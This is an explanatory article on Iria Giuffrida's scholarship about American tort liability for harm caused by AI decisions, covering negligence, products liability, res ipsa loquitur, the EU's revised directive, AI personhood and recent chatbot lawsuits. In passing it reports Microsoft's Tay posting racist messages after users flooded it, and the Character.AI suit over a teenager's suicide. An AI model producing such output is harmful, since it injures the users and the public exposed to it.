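# Iria Giuffrida on legal liability for AI decision-making

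## Giuffrida's work and the tort law behind it

Liability for AI decision-making concerns who must pay when a decision by an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm. It could be the company that wrote the software, the people who trained it, the maker of the device it runs on, its owner or its user. If none of them is liable, the injured person bears the loss. In *Liability for AI Decision-Making*, Iria Giuffrida (2019) asked whether American tort law, under which people can sue for compensation for civil wrongs, can handle these cases or whether AI needs new rules. She sorted the possible answers into four groups.

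Giuffrida's article began as a talk on February 15, 2019, at *Rise of the Machines*, a symposium that the Fordham Law Review held with Fordham Law School's Neuroscience and Law Center. In their *Foreword* to the published papers, Denno and Surujnath (2019) write that the organizers wanted to bring together neuroscientists, computer scientists, lawyers and business people to discuss problems that AI already posed or soon would. Other speakers took narrower subjects, such as bias in finance or legal personhood for robots (the capacity to own assets and be sued, as a corporation can). Giuffrida's paper is an eighteen-page survey, and she covers quickly points that she would have to argue in a longer work.

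### Career and writings

Giuffrida came to the subject from litigation. She took her first law degree and her doctorate at Queen Mary, University of London, and a master's degree at William & Mary Law School in Virginia, where she arrived in 2001. She worked for the European Ombudsman in Brussels and then practiced as a commercial litigator, first at Dechert in London and Brussels and later at Enyo Law, a London disputes firm. Her William & Mary profile lists cases on competition, energy, construction and financial services, so her practice was in business disputes, not personal injury. In the 2019 article she calls herself a "cynical former litigator" and adds lawsuits over new technology to Benjamin Franklin's list of certainties, death and taxes.

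The law school appointed Giuffrida Professor of the Practice of Law in 2020. She had led research on AI and connected devices since July 2017 at the Center for Legal and Court Technology, which the school runs with the National Center for State Courts, according to its announcement, *Iria Giuffrida Appointed Professor of the Practice of Law*. She helped develop the school's AI course with Fredric Lederer, the Center's director, and they taught it together. The school first offered the course in spring 2018. She became an assistant dean in 2023 and is now the university's Associate Provost for Faculty Affairs & Development.

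Her writings on law and technology include:

- *Legal, Practical and Ethical Implications of the Use of Technology in European Courtrooms* (2004), an early article on technology in court.
- *A Legal Perspective on the Trials and Tribulations of AI* (2018), with Lederer and Nicolas Vermeys of the Université de Montréal, which treats AI as one part of a larger technological ecosystem.
- *Liability for AI Decision-Making* (2019), which builds on the 2018 article.
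- *Keeping AI Under Observation* (2020), with Taylor Treece, on how AI may change the level of care that the law expects of physicians.
- *Smart Cities and Sustainability*, from the start of the 2020s, on who answers for decisions when private companies run a city's sensors and data.
- A 2025 study, with five co-authors, of American legal views on liability for the security of connected products.

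The Silicon Valley Community Foundation supported both the 2018 and 2019 articles with a grant funded by Cisco Systems, which also helped pay for the AI course. Cisco makes networking equipment that connected devices use to exchange data, so it has a stake in who pays when those devices fail. The 2018 article also takes its two mining examples from a book by Cisco's Maciej Kranz. Both articles disclose the grant, and neither reads as a defense of the industry. The first worked example in the 2019 article, for instance, is a poorly secured household gadget whose seller had never thought of it as a risk.

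### How tort law decides who pays

Most American tort law is state law, which judges have built up case by case. The details vary by state, but the main claims are much the same. Giuffrida notes that when a device hurts someone, the suit usually alleges either negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) or products liability (the responsibility of makers and sellers for defective goods).

Suppose a man mows the grass beside a sidewalk without first picking up the stones, and the blade throws one into a passing woman's eye. To win a negligence claim, she must first show that he owed her a duty of care. He did, because anyone who runs a machine next to a path owes reasonable care to the people on it. She must also show that he breached that duty, meaning he took less care than a reasonable person would have. Even if he believed the grass was clear, he is in breach if a reasonable person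 would have checked. A jury can weigh the small effort of picking up the stones against the risk to someone's sight.

She must then show that the breach was both a factual and a proximate cause of her injury. It is a factual cause if the injury would not have happened without it. That test is met here, because the blade would have had nothing to throw if he had cleared the stones. Proximate cause limits how far liability extends, because the consequences of any act continue indefinitely. For example, if the woman cries out, a passing driver might turn to look and hit a utility pole, cutting the power to a restaurant two miles away and spoiling a freezer full of fish. Careless mowing is a factual cause of the spoiled fish, but a court would very probably refuse to make the man pay for it, because losses of that kind are not what makes careless mowing dangerous.

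Giuffrida cites *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), a case most American law students read in their first year, for the point that factual cause is not enough to establish liability. As railroad employees helped a passenger onto a train, he dropped a package of fireworks. The fireworks exploded, and a heavy scale fell on Helen Palsgraf elsewhere in the station. New York's highest court rejected her claim because the employees could not have foreseen that jostling a passenger with a plain package would endanger someone standing where she was.

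The last element is damage. If the stone had missed, the man would have been just as careless, but the woman would have had no claim.

The injured person might prefer to sue the company that made the mower, which probably has more money than its owner. Lawyers call such a defendant a "deep pocket", and products liability often gives her several to choose from, because she can sue any business in the chain of sale. She has to prove that the mower was defective, but not that the company was careless in the ordinary sense. The defect may be a manufacturing mistake, such as a badly welded blade, or a missing warning. Arguments about AI mostly concern a third kind, a defect in design.

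On design defects, Giuffrida relies on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of American tort law, which many courts follow. A design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Suppose the mower throws its clippings out through an open chute, and a hinged flap costing a few dollars would have stopped the stone and left the mower just as useful. The woman would then have a strong case. If the only way to stop every stone were to enclose the blade so tightly that it no longer cut grass, she would have no case on design, however bad her injury.

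The *Restatement*'s test for design defects is less strict than it may sound, because it covers only *foreseeable* risks. Giuffrida goes further, writing later in the article that courts may find a better way to have avoided the harm through "perfect hindsight". Under the *Restatement*, a company that could not have known of a danger when it sold the product has a good defense to a design claim, much like its defense in negligence. Strict liability is therefore closer to negligence for a design than for a bad weld, where care is no defense. This matters for AI because many of the harms that worry Giuffrida are ones that nobody foresaw.

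Under the *Restatement*'s rule for components, as Giuffrida and colleagues describe it, the seller of a part is liable if the part is defective and causes the harm, or if the seller was substantially involved in building it into the product and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm. A firm that only supplies sound blades to the mower company is not liable. Software makers may also fall outside products liability because the law has traditionally treated software as a service rather than a product. Giuffrida noted this in 2019, adding that no court had applied strict products liability to software, although a federal appeals court had suggested in 1991 that this might be possible. Strict products liability is easier to apply to a program inside a mower than to one that a customer uses over the internet.

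Giuffrida sees these rules as aiming to compensate victims and deter harmful conduct. A judgment for the woman would pay her medical bills, and it would give the next owner a reason to pick up stones and the company a reason to fit a flap. One aim can be met without the other. A judgment against someone with no money compensates nobody, though it still deters a little. Victims paid from a public fund are compensated in full, but the payment may deter no one. The 2018 article also raises the concern that rules meant to discourage wrongdoing may discourage useful inventions while lawmakers decide how to change those rules.

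### Machine learning and the black box

The mower could instead be a robot that steers itself and uses a camera to tell grass from stones, toys and feet. Its developers show the program many labeled pictures rather than writing rules for what a foot looks like, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its guesses mostly match the labels. This is machine learning, which the 2018 article defines as a computer's ability to modify its own programming in light of new data. The article's example is a factory computer that lowers the temperature from 69 degrees to 67 after finding that workers do better on cooler afternoons.

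Such a system outputs a probability. The robot's program may rate a patch of lawn as 97 percent likely to be grass, and sometimes such a patch will not be grass. Even a well-made system will therefore make some mistakes, and a single mistake does not prove carelessness or bad design. A lawyer for the injured woman would want to know how often the robot errs, how often a reasonable competitor's robot errs, and what it would have cost to do better.

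Giuffrida divides the making of a learning system into three steps: people write the underlying program, they train it, and it then modifies itself as new data and feedback come in. Each step can go wrong. The training data may be too thin or biased, and later data may corrupt a system that worked well at first. The 2018 article gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its exchanges on Twitter and began to post racist messages within twenty-four hours, after users had flooded it with them. Giuffrida grants that her outline is simplified. Many systems skip the third step, learning only before release and staying fixed until the developer issues an update. If the robot's program has not changed between the sale and the accident, experts can test exactly what the company sold. If it has kept learning on the owner's lawn, the company can argue that the fault arose after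 the sale, and perhaps that what it learned there caused the fault.

Either way, the experts will struggle to explain why the robot mistook a foot for grass. Lawyers and engineers call this the black box problem, and Giuffrida and her colleagues identify two causes. One is that companies protect their programs as trade secrets, but a legislature can fix that by ordering disclosure after an accident. The other is technical. Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses layered networks loosely modeled on the brain. Its results depend on thousands or many millions of numbers that the program has set itself. The article's upper figure is about 100 million, and the largest models today have more than a thousand times as many. An engineer can read every one of these numbers and still be unable to explain the result. Giuffrida and her co-authors add that it may be impossible to work out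 afterwards which data the system relied on, a difficulty she raises again in the 2019 article.

Anyone can photograph a chute with no flap, but the victim of a learning system often has no comparable evidence. This makes it harder to prove the elements that require the victim to identify something specific: the careless act in negligence, the better design in products liability, and factual cause in both. The difficulty is smaller where tests can stand in for an explanation. If the robot fails to stop for feet in one trial out of ten and a rival's fails in one out of ten thousand, the woman's lawyers can rely heavily on the comparison without examining how the robot's system works.

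### What the system does, and where the person stands

AI systems differ in how much they decide, and Giuffrida borrows a division into four functions. A descriptive system reports what happened, such as the robot's blade striking something at 4:10. A diagnostic system explains why it happened, perhaps because a worn sensor missed a stone. A predictive system estimates what will happen, such as the sensor failing within a month. A prescriptive system decides what to do and does it, as when the robot picks the hour, starts the blade and steers. A single product may perform all four functions, but the division is still useful in a lawsuit. With the first three, a person usually acts on the output before anyone gets hurt, so that person's conduct comes under scrutiny along with the machine's performance.

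The other distinction concerns that person's role and uses terms from the military. Someone is in the loop if she makes the decision with the system's help, on the loop if she supervises the system and can step in, and out of the loop if she has no part in the decision. The robot's owner is in the loop if she gets a phone alert about a possible obstacle and taps "continue", on the loop if she watches with a stop button in her hand, and out of the loop if the robot mows while she is at work.

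Giuffrida's examples of people out of the loop do not fit the definition neatly. She cites the Boeing 737 Max crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, in which an automatic system allegedly pushed the nose down when its sensors detected a possible stall. She also cites the cruise ship *Viking Sky*, whose engines reportedly shut down in a North Sea storm because sensors had detected low oil. The planes and the ship had trained crews aboard, but the crews lacked effective control when they needed it. A person's presence, or even a formal duty to supervise, is therefore little evidence that she could have prevented the harm. None of these accidents depended on machine learning, since automation with fixed rules can exclude people from control just as thoroughly.

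Placing a person in the loop also adds a possible defendant. European Union data protection law calls for some human review of automated decisions that have legal or similar effects, and Giuffrida observes that the reviewer, or the reviewer's employer, may then be liable. In the mower case, the owner who taps "continue" has made a choice that a jury can judge. The owner on the porch may have been careless if she looked away, though a jury should consider how much time she had to react. The owner at work did nothing at the moment of the accident, so a negligence claim against her has to rest on an earlier choice, such as running the robot at an hour when children walk home from school. The 2018 article predicts that owners and operators will be liable for injuries that their property causes, "intelligent" or not. That is too broad as a statement of negligence law, because owning the robot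 is not in itself a breach. If the owner has chosen sensibly, the injured woman's remaining claim is against the company that made the robot.

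## Why harm from connected AI is hard to trace

A robot mower is a fairly simple case because it works alone and one company sells it. Many AI systems depend on devices and data from other companies. In the 2018 article, Giuffrida and colleagues argue that this dependence creates the main legal risk, and that lawyers need to know how AI, connected devices and data affect one another, as well as whether each device is safe on its own. Giuffrida repeated the point in 2019, calling the combination the "AI Ecosystem". It consists of AI systems, the sensors and internet-connected devices (the "internet of things") that supply them with data, and the people who program and use them.

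One example in the 2018 paper is an underground gold mine in Canada with more than 1,000 workers. Its owner, Goldcorp, tracks people and equipment with radio tags and controls the ventilation over the same wireless network, which saves at least $1.5 million in energy costs. The authors then suppose that a learning program also moves miners to more productive areas. If the program receives false data, it could send them somewhere dangerous even though its developer did nothing wrong. The authors also cite a real but less dangerous error, in which Google's search engine displayed the false answer that Barack Obama was a Muslim. It had taken the answer from websites that published the claim.

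When a connected AI system hurts someone, the firms that collected or processed its data are also possible defendants. Courts have dealt with complicated industries before, and Botero Arcila's *AI Liability in Europe* gives energy and pharmaceuticals as examples. She thinks AI is harder because people affected by its outputs rarely know how the system produced them, because many companies contribute parts that interact in unpredictable ways, and because it can produce results that nobody explicitly programmed.

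### The dam

Giuffrida takes her main example from her colleague Fredric Lederer. A power company replaces the human-operated controls of a hydroelectric dam with a fully autonomous AI system. Sensors in and around the dam measure temperature, moisture and stress, and send their readings over the internet to the company's head office, about five hundred miles away. The AI there decides how much water to release and sends instructions to a unit in the dam's control room. It keeps modifying its own programming to produce the most electricity at the lowest cost while keeping the community safe, and it also learns from the systems that run other dams.

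One night the AI fully opens the emergency floodgates, flooding one thousand homes. The company investigates but cannot find the cause. The sensors come from several manufacturers, and perhaps nobody had used them together before.

Giuffrida lists six possible causes but does not estimate how likely each one is. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the problem of proof.

| Possible cause | Invented probability | Who might be liable |
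|---|---|---|
| Defective AI design | 25% | The AI's developer |
| Defective AI training | 20% | The firm that trained it |
| Defective sensors | 20% | One or more sensor makers |
| Unforeseen effects of combining many data inputs | 15% | Unclear |
| AI operating on wrong sensor or remote data | 10% | A data supplier, or whoever failed to check the data |
| Outside interference, accidental or deliberate | 10% | The intruder, or a firm with poor security |

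In a civil case, the homeowners usually have to show that a particular defendant more likely than not caused the flood. No cause in the table passes 50 percent. Even a company that both designed and trained the AI reaches only 45 percent, and the sensor makers share 20 percent among them. Each defendant could truthfully tell the jury that something else probably caused the flood. The homeowners would then recover nothing, although the chance that somebody supplied a defective AI or sensor is 65 percent. This also weakens deterrence, because a developer that caused 45 percent of many such floods might never have to pay for one.

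New evidence would change these odds. If the sensor makers showed that their devices had worked properly, the developer's share would rise to 45 of the remaining 80 points, or 56 percent, and the homeowners could win. Ruling out only interference would raise it to exactly 50 percent, just short of what the homeowners need. A court might also treat the unforeseen data effects as a design defect, since a developer can foresee that sensors will sometimes produce strange combinations of readings, even if it can't foresee which ones. That would raise the developer's share to 60 percent without any new evidence.

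The homeowners might not need to identify the cause. A mechanical limit on the floodgates, or a rule that a person must approve opening them fully, would probably have prevented the flood whichever of the six causes was at work. The homeowners could therefore sue the power company for running the dam without either safeguard. They would have to prove that a reasonable operator would have had one, and the company could answer that a delay in opening the gates during a real emergency might destroy the dam. A jury can weigh those risks without knowing what happened inside the AI. Giuffrida comes close to this argument in a footnote, where she says that if an outsider caused the flood, poor cybersecurity may itself be the defect.

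Giuffrida is right that the cause of harm may be impossible to establish in some cases, but her dam example does not show that tort law cannot handle such cases. A homeowner's claim is hardest to prove if the homeowner must show which component failed.

### Inferring negligence from the accident

When nobody can explain an accident, tort law sometimes offers a rule called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), under which a court may infer negligence from the kind of accident that happened. In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not show what had gone wrong inside, but barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless.

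Giuffrida describes the doctrine as a rule for cases in which negligence is the only reasonable explanation, and writes that it "cannot apply here" because outside interference, at least, is another possible explanation. Many courts require less. In *Smith v. City of Chester*, a Pennsylvania court quoted the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, under which the evidence must have "sufficiently eliminated" other responsible causes. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Res Ipsa Loquitur*, a set of teaching notes, adds that the elimination need not be complete. In *District of Columbia v. Wayne Singleton, et al.*, a case about a vehicle that left the road, Maryland's highest court required proof that the defendant's negligence was a more probable cause than some other interfering force. Under these tests, a 10 percent chance that a hacker was responsible would not defeat the homeowners' claim.

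The newer *Restatement (Third)* instead allows a jury to infer negligence if accidents of this type ordinarily happen because a class of people is negligent and the defendant is the relevant member of that class. In the dam case, the class might be dam operators, and the homeowners would not have to show that the operator exclusively controlled everything connected to the AI.

Some courts are closer to Giuffrida's position. Justice Hickman of the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a ruling for International Paper in a case where the defendant had to be responsible for all reasonably probable causes of the accident. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 417* (2025), still requires that the defendant alone controlled whatever caused the harm. *Leikach v Royal Crown Bottling Company of Baltimore Inc* quotes an earlier Maryland decision about an exploding soda bottle,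 in which the judges refused to apply the doctrine to either the bottler or the delicatessen because the evidence left too many other possible causes. They acknowledged that several courts elsewhere had made both the bottler and the seller clear themselves in such cases. The outcome for the dam may therefore depend on which state it is in.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody has much experience with self-modifying dam controls. According to the commentary in New York State Courts' *3.02 Res Ipsa Loquitor*, the inference of negligence usually rests on experience the community shares, although in medical malpractice cases experts can supply what jurors lack. Jurors know about falling barrels, but an expert would need records of how such systems fail to say that an AI rarely opens floodgates without someone's negligence. For a new technology, those records may not exist.

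The homeowners again have their strongest case against the power company, which removed the human operators, connected the controls to the internet and holds the records of what the system did. They would probably fail against a single sensor maker, since other causes are much more likely. Saying the doctrine "cannot apply" is therefore too strong, but it would not guarantee a win, because in most states the jury may draw the inference but does not have to.

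The 2018 article makes the opposite mistake. Giuffrida and her co-authors compare the doctrine to a provision of Quebec's Civil Code, under which the custodian of an object must pay for harm from its "autonomous act" unless he proves he was not at fault. They write that American-style common law likewise presumes negligence when someone's property harms another person. That rule would make the dam case easy, but an American plaintiff must first show that the accident is a kind that usually involves negligence.

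### Defective products and sound parts

Products liability does not require proof of carelessness, and it similarly lets juries draw an inference from an unexplained accident. In *Myrlak v. Port Auth. of NY and NJ*, Coleman (1999) wrote for the New Jersey Supreme Court about an office chair that had collapsed under a worker, whose expert could not identify a specific defect. The court held that res ipsa loquitur generally does not apply in strict products liability cases and adopted a rule from the *Restatement (Third)* instead. Under that rule, a jury may infer a defect from the accident itself if it is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and if causes other than a defect present at the time of sale were not solely responsible.

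This rule helps the homeowners if one company sold the entire control system. They could argue that a properly working system does not empty a reservoir onto a town, without having to say whether the design, the training or a sensor was to blame. In the invented figures, those three causes add up to 65 percent. The seller's best reply would be that the AI had learned something dangerous from other dams after the sale. The homeowners could answer that a system that could learn this was defective from the start.

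The rule helps much less if the power company bought the parts separately and combined them itself, as Giuffrida's version suggests. Under the rule for components, a sensor maker that only supplied accurate sensors would not be liable, even if their readings caused the AI to make a mistake. The 2018 authors expect plaintiffs to "sue everyone", but they warn that blame may be spread too widely for courts to determine who is liable.

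### The smoke detector and its contract

Giuffrida's other example involves a much smaller system. A homeowner buys a cheap smoke detector that connects to her Wi-Fi and sends fire alerts to her phone. A year later, a hacker gets into her computer through the detector, steals her banking data and uses it, causing her great harm. The detector was cheap because its cybersecurity was poor. Its seller had taken reasonable steps to protect the company's own computers but had never considered the detector a risk.

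The cause is clear here, so the dispute is over foreseeability, which limits both the duty of care and proximate cause. The seller would argue that nobody expects a smoke detector to lead to bank fraud, but the legal test is what a reasonable seller would have foreseen, and failing to think about the risk may itself be negligent. Giuffrida cites a 2017 case in which hackers reached a casino's network through a sensor in an aquarium. After such reports, a company selling connected devices would struggle to call this kind of attack unforeseeable.

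Another obstacle for the homeowner is that many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. In *The Internet of Torts*, Crootof (2019) counts this restriction among the rules that protect makers of connected devices, and argues that contract and tort law together shield these companies. She focuses mainly on harm caused when companies remotely change or switch off a device, as when a lender disables a car days after a missed payment. The buyer has usually accepted terms that permit the interference and limit the company's liability. Similar terms could stop the homeowner from suing over the smoke detector. The families below the dam signed no contract, so they don't face this obstacle.

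Giuffrida and five co-authors later studied such terms in *We Can't Allow IoT Vendors to Pass Off All Such Liability* (Mandal, Ami and colleagues, 2025). They examined who pays when a hacker exploits a flaw in a connected product that has a security certificate, analyzing contracts from 20 vendors and surveying 18 legal professionals. The vendors excluded liability as far as they could, sometimes unlawfully. The legal professionals' views contrasted sharply with the contracts, even though lawyers had drafted them. The researchers call for a clear liability framework that would give vendors a reason to secure their products.

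Co-author Adwait Nadkarni said on the podcast Business of Tech (2026) that manufacturers can use certification to protect themselves from liability, while the laboratories that certify products often compete on speed and convenience and disclaim responsibility for what they approve. He also mentioned smoke detectors whose terms were vague about acceptable use and warranty.

The contracts are the stronger evidence in the study because anyone can read what a company wrote, although 20 vendors are a small part of the market. Eighteen respondents are too few to measure opinion among American lawyers. If 12 of them agreed on something, the true share in the profession could be anywhere from about 40 to 85 percent, even with a random sample. The contrast between their answers and the contracts is also less surprising given that a lawyer who drafts for a vendor is trying to protect the vendor, and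 might give a different answer when asked who ought to pay.

An unlawful exclusion of liability can still deter consumers from suing. The Federmann Cyber Security Center's *The Perils of Liability Disclaimers in 'Internet of Things' Contracts* cites evidence that they hesitate when a contract term is against them, even if a court would probably not enforce it. Tenants, for example, feel bound by void terms in their leases. The smoke detector's owner may therefore give up a good claim after reading the fine print.

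### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has changed its law to deal with several of these problems. Botero Arcila analyzes two directives that the European Commission proposed in 2022. One would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The other became Directive 2024/2853, which replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules. As adopted in October 2024, it covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into their own law. Products placed on the market by that date stay under the 1985 rules.

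The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it comes inside a device or over the internet. If the dam were in Europe and its control system were new enough, the homeowners could sue the developer without proving negligence. If they presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and system records, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refused, the court would presume that the product was defective.

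The court would also presume a defect if the homeowners showed that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use had caused the damage. Fully opening the floodgates for no apparent reason might qualify, but the homeowners would still have to trace the malfunction to the developer's product rather than, for instance, a separate sensor. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court would presume a defect, or its causal link to the flood, once the homeowners showed that it was likely. The developer could then try to rebut the presumption.

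The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage. If national courts read it as more than 50 percent, a developer that is 45 percent likely to be responsible would avoid liability. If they accept a serious possibility, the homeowners would win unless the developer could prove it was not responsible. The rule helps most in cases like the dam, where the evidence suggests that one company is responsible but does not quite prove it.

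The developer would also lose some of its American defenses. It could not avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was software or an update under its control. If a defect in its product contributed to the flood, the developer would owe just as much even if a hacker also played a part. It could still avoid liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect, unless the member state has excluded that defense. If the power company only bought and used the system, the homeowners would have to sue it under national law.

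The directive helps the smoke detector's owner less. The seller could not use its contract to exclude liability under the directive, but the directive covers only death and injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of personal data. The hacker copied her banking data and left it intact, so she would need another legal basis to recover the money she lost.

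## Does AI need new liability rules?

The main question of the 2019 article is whether American law needs new rules for AI, and Giuffrida finds four answers in the literature:

- Give AI legal personhood, so that victims can sue the system itself.
- Leave AI alone and let judges apply existing law.
- Rely on "robot common sense", with courts adapting ideas such as reasonableness to machines that improve as they learn.
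- Write new rules for AI, which could differ by type of harm or go into the software itself.

She describes these as points on a continuum. Robot common sense matters most when a doctor or judge relies on a system's advice. The other three matter to any victim seeking compensation.

### Making AI a legal person

In the 2018 article, Giuffrida and colleagues first consider what legal status a legislature could give AI. AI could be property, with its user, owner or maker responsible for it; a semi-autonomous being, like a child or an agent who acts for someone else; or a full legal person, like a corporation. They expect the law to treat AI as property in the near future, which would also require the least new legislation.

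They say little about treating AI as an agent, though doing so could help victims. Employers generally have to pay for harm that employees wrongfully cause at work, even if the employer took every care. If a landscaping firm's robot counted as its employee, the woman from the mowing example could sue the firm without proving that a person there was careless. The court would still have to decide what counts as wrongful conduct by a robot, perhaps by asking what a careful gardener would have done.

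The authors are skeptical of full personhood for AI. They argue that a computer that wins at *Jeopardy!* or Go may be intelligent, but that legal capacity depends on reason. They borrow the distinction from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who held that people use intelligence to manipulate the world and reason to find out what is true. Someone with savant syndrome may make extraordinary calculations and still be legally incompetent. Similarly, Microsoft's chatbot Tay could write coherent posts without understanding why they were offensive.

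They then compare AI with animals and conclude that, if AI is not property, animal law suits it best. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt had argued that animals are conscious, but the law does not punish them because nothing suggests they can reflect on their actions as their own. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, had put the intelligence of most AI systems at about the level of a frog's. Under animal law, the keeper of a tiger is liable for any harm it does, while the owner of a dog is usually liable only for foreseeable harm. An AI system with no record of harm and no obvious danger would be treated like the dog.

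Progress in AI has made part of this argument outdated. Current models prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and they can explain in detail why Tay's posts were offensive. The frog comparison no longer holds, and Tay is no longer evidence of what chatbots can't understand. Hildebrandt's point stands, because a model can write a good apology without blame meaning anything to it. Computers also still own nothing, while their owners and makers have assets. The authors find a precedent in the law of slavery, which they condemn. Courts in some states made masters pay for harm done by enslaved people, who had no means to pay themselves.

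Agreement on how well computers reason would not settle whether they should be legal persons. A newborn baby is a legal person, though she cannot reason, make a contract or commit a crime. A corporation is one too, and it reasons only through the people who run it. Legislatures made corporations legal persons because it was useful, so the better question is whether making AI a legal person would help the people it injures.

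Giuffrida (2019) makes this conditional on the AI being able to hold assets, either directly or through a company that acts for it, because otherwise a victim who wins in court collects nothing. AI may already be able to hold assets. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) argues that American company statutes can let software own property and make contracts. For example, a founder might set up a limited liability company whose rules oblige it to follow a program's decisions.

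Insurance could take the place of assets. Giuffrida and colleagues mention a 1996 proposal by Curtis Karnow, under which developers would submit a program for certification and pay a premium that rose with the program's intelligence, and therefore its risk. They also suggest a compulsory fund, modeled on the international funds that compensate victims of tanker oil spills.

Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin who also spoke at the Fordham symposium, wrote in *Robot, Inc* (2019) that AI would call into question how the law divides responsibility between manufacturers and users. In *Robot Liability* (2018), published by Oxford Law Blogs, he had already argued that legal personhood for robots is a bad solution because it would protect their makers and owners from liability, much as a company protects its shareholders. If the law required each robot to carry $1 million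 of insurance and one caused $5 million of injuries, its victims would go without $4 million, even if the maker could easily pay, and the maker would have less reason to prevent the next accident. Wagner accepts that there may be arguments for capping what makers owe, but thinks legislatures should debate a cap openly.

He allows one exception, which is also the best argument for personhood. When users can assemble a robot from separately sold hardware and software, or change its safety features, victims may be unable to tell which part failed. They could then claim from the robot's insurer, which would pay them and pursue the responsible company afterwards. That would help the families below the dam, but a law could do the same without making the AI a person, by requiring the power company to insure the dam and pay for any flood it causes.

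A 2022 Idaho law denies legal personhood to AI, along with animals and inanimate objects, and a 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies from granting or recognizing it. Neither law would clearly prevent an arrangement like Bayern's, because the legal person there is the company.

### Leaving AI to existing law

People who oppose new rules for AI think that general rules handle new technology better than special ones. They cite Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, who warned in 1996 against teaching a "law of the horse". He observed that many cases involve horses because people sell them, race them and get kicked by them. A course that collected these cases would teach little, since kicks fall under tort law and sales under contract law. By the same reasoning, general tort law should cover an injury caused by a robot mower that uses AI.

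Earlier technology laws support his warning. Giuffrida and colleagues point to a 1995 Utah statute on digital signatures, which the state repealed in 2006, partly because it required a technology that had proved a poor choice. A 2012 District of Columbia law required every autonomous vehicle to have a driver in the control seat, ready to take over. In 2018 General Motors announced cars without steering wheels or pedals, which could not have met that requirement.

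Giuffrida gives products liability as this camp's evidence that the legal system can cope with difficulties in proving causation. The example does not quite fit, because products liability relaxed the requirement to prove fault, not causation. In Giuffrida's summary of the rules, the first question is whether the product caused the harm, so these rules do little for a victim who cannot tell which company's product failed.

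Courts have occasionally relaxed the rules on causation too, and *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) is a better example. A woman blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, but could not say which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court allowed her to recover from the manufacturers according to their shares of the market. Those manufacturers had all sold the same drug, whereas the companies that supplied the dam sold different products, most of which were probably sound. A court would have to go further and hold each company liable in proportion to the probability that it was to blame.

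Giuffrida also considers no-fault compensation for self-driving cars. A surtax on each car would finance a fund for people injured by the cars, who would receive money without showing why the car hurt them. Her precedents for replacing lawsuits are no-fault car insurance and the fund Congress created after the September 11 attacks, which protected the airlines from potentially massive liability. If each self-driving car caused an average of $150 of injuries a year and lasted ten years, a surtax of $1,500 plus administrative costs would cover the claims.

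A flat surtax is a poor deterrent because a careful manufacturer pays as much per car as a careless one. Charging each manufacturer according to its injury record would fix most of this problem. The scheme also suits cars better than many other products, since a pedestrian hit by a car usually knows what caused her injury, while a burglary victim may never find out that the thief got in by hacking a smoke detector. The scheme would need a statute, a tax and someone to run the fund, so it is hard to describe as a hands-off approach to AI.

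### Software as a product since 2019

Giuffrida wrote that no case had applied strict products liability to software, which at the time was an argument for new legislation. Courts have since moved toward treating software as a product. In 2022 a Florida trial court ruled that Lyft's app was a product. The plaintiff, whom a Lyft driver had hit, alleged that the app's defective design had distracted the driver. In 2023 a federal court in California allowed product liability claims over certain features of social media platforms.

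*Garcia v. Character Technologies* extended this to generative AI in May 2025. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her teenage son, Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide after conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. The defendants argued that the app was a service, but the federal judge held that it was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, though not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. At that early stage, the judge also declined to hold that the chatbots' output was speech, which the First Amendment might protect.

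This distinction helps victims because a jury can judge a missing age check without understanding how the model produced a particular sentence. An article in Lawfare makes a similar case for products liability in general, which focuses on defects in the product rather than its developers' often opaque practices. According to AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, the ruling suggests that existing law is flexible enough to deal with AI harms without new doctrines.

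A ruling on a motion to dismiss is weak support for that conclusion, because the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Garcia never had to persuade a jury that a design defect caused her son's death, because Character.AI settled, as Stan (2026) notes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman thought that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, but also that such lawsuits might eventually destroy the AI industry.

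On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI, which Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Mark Geistfeld of New York University leads an American Law Institute project on civil liability for AI. In *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI* (2025), he describes courts as only starting to confront whether software is a product or a service.

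Congress could answer that question by statute. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue AI companies under federal law. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* supports the bill because it would give victims a way to seek justice and developers a reason to put safety first. A New Jersey bill would impose strict liability on chatbot providers, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

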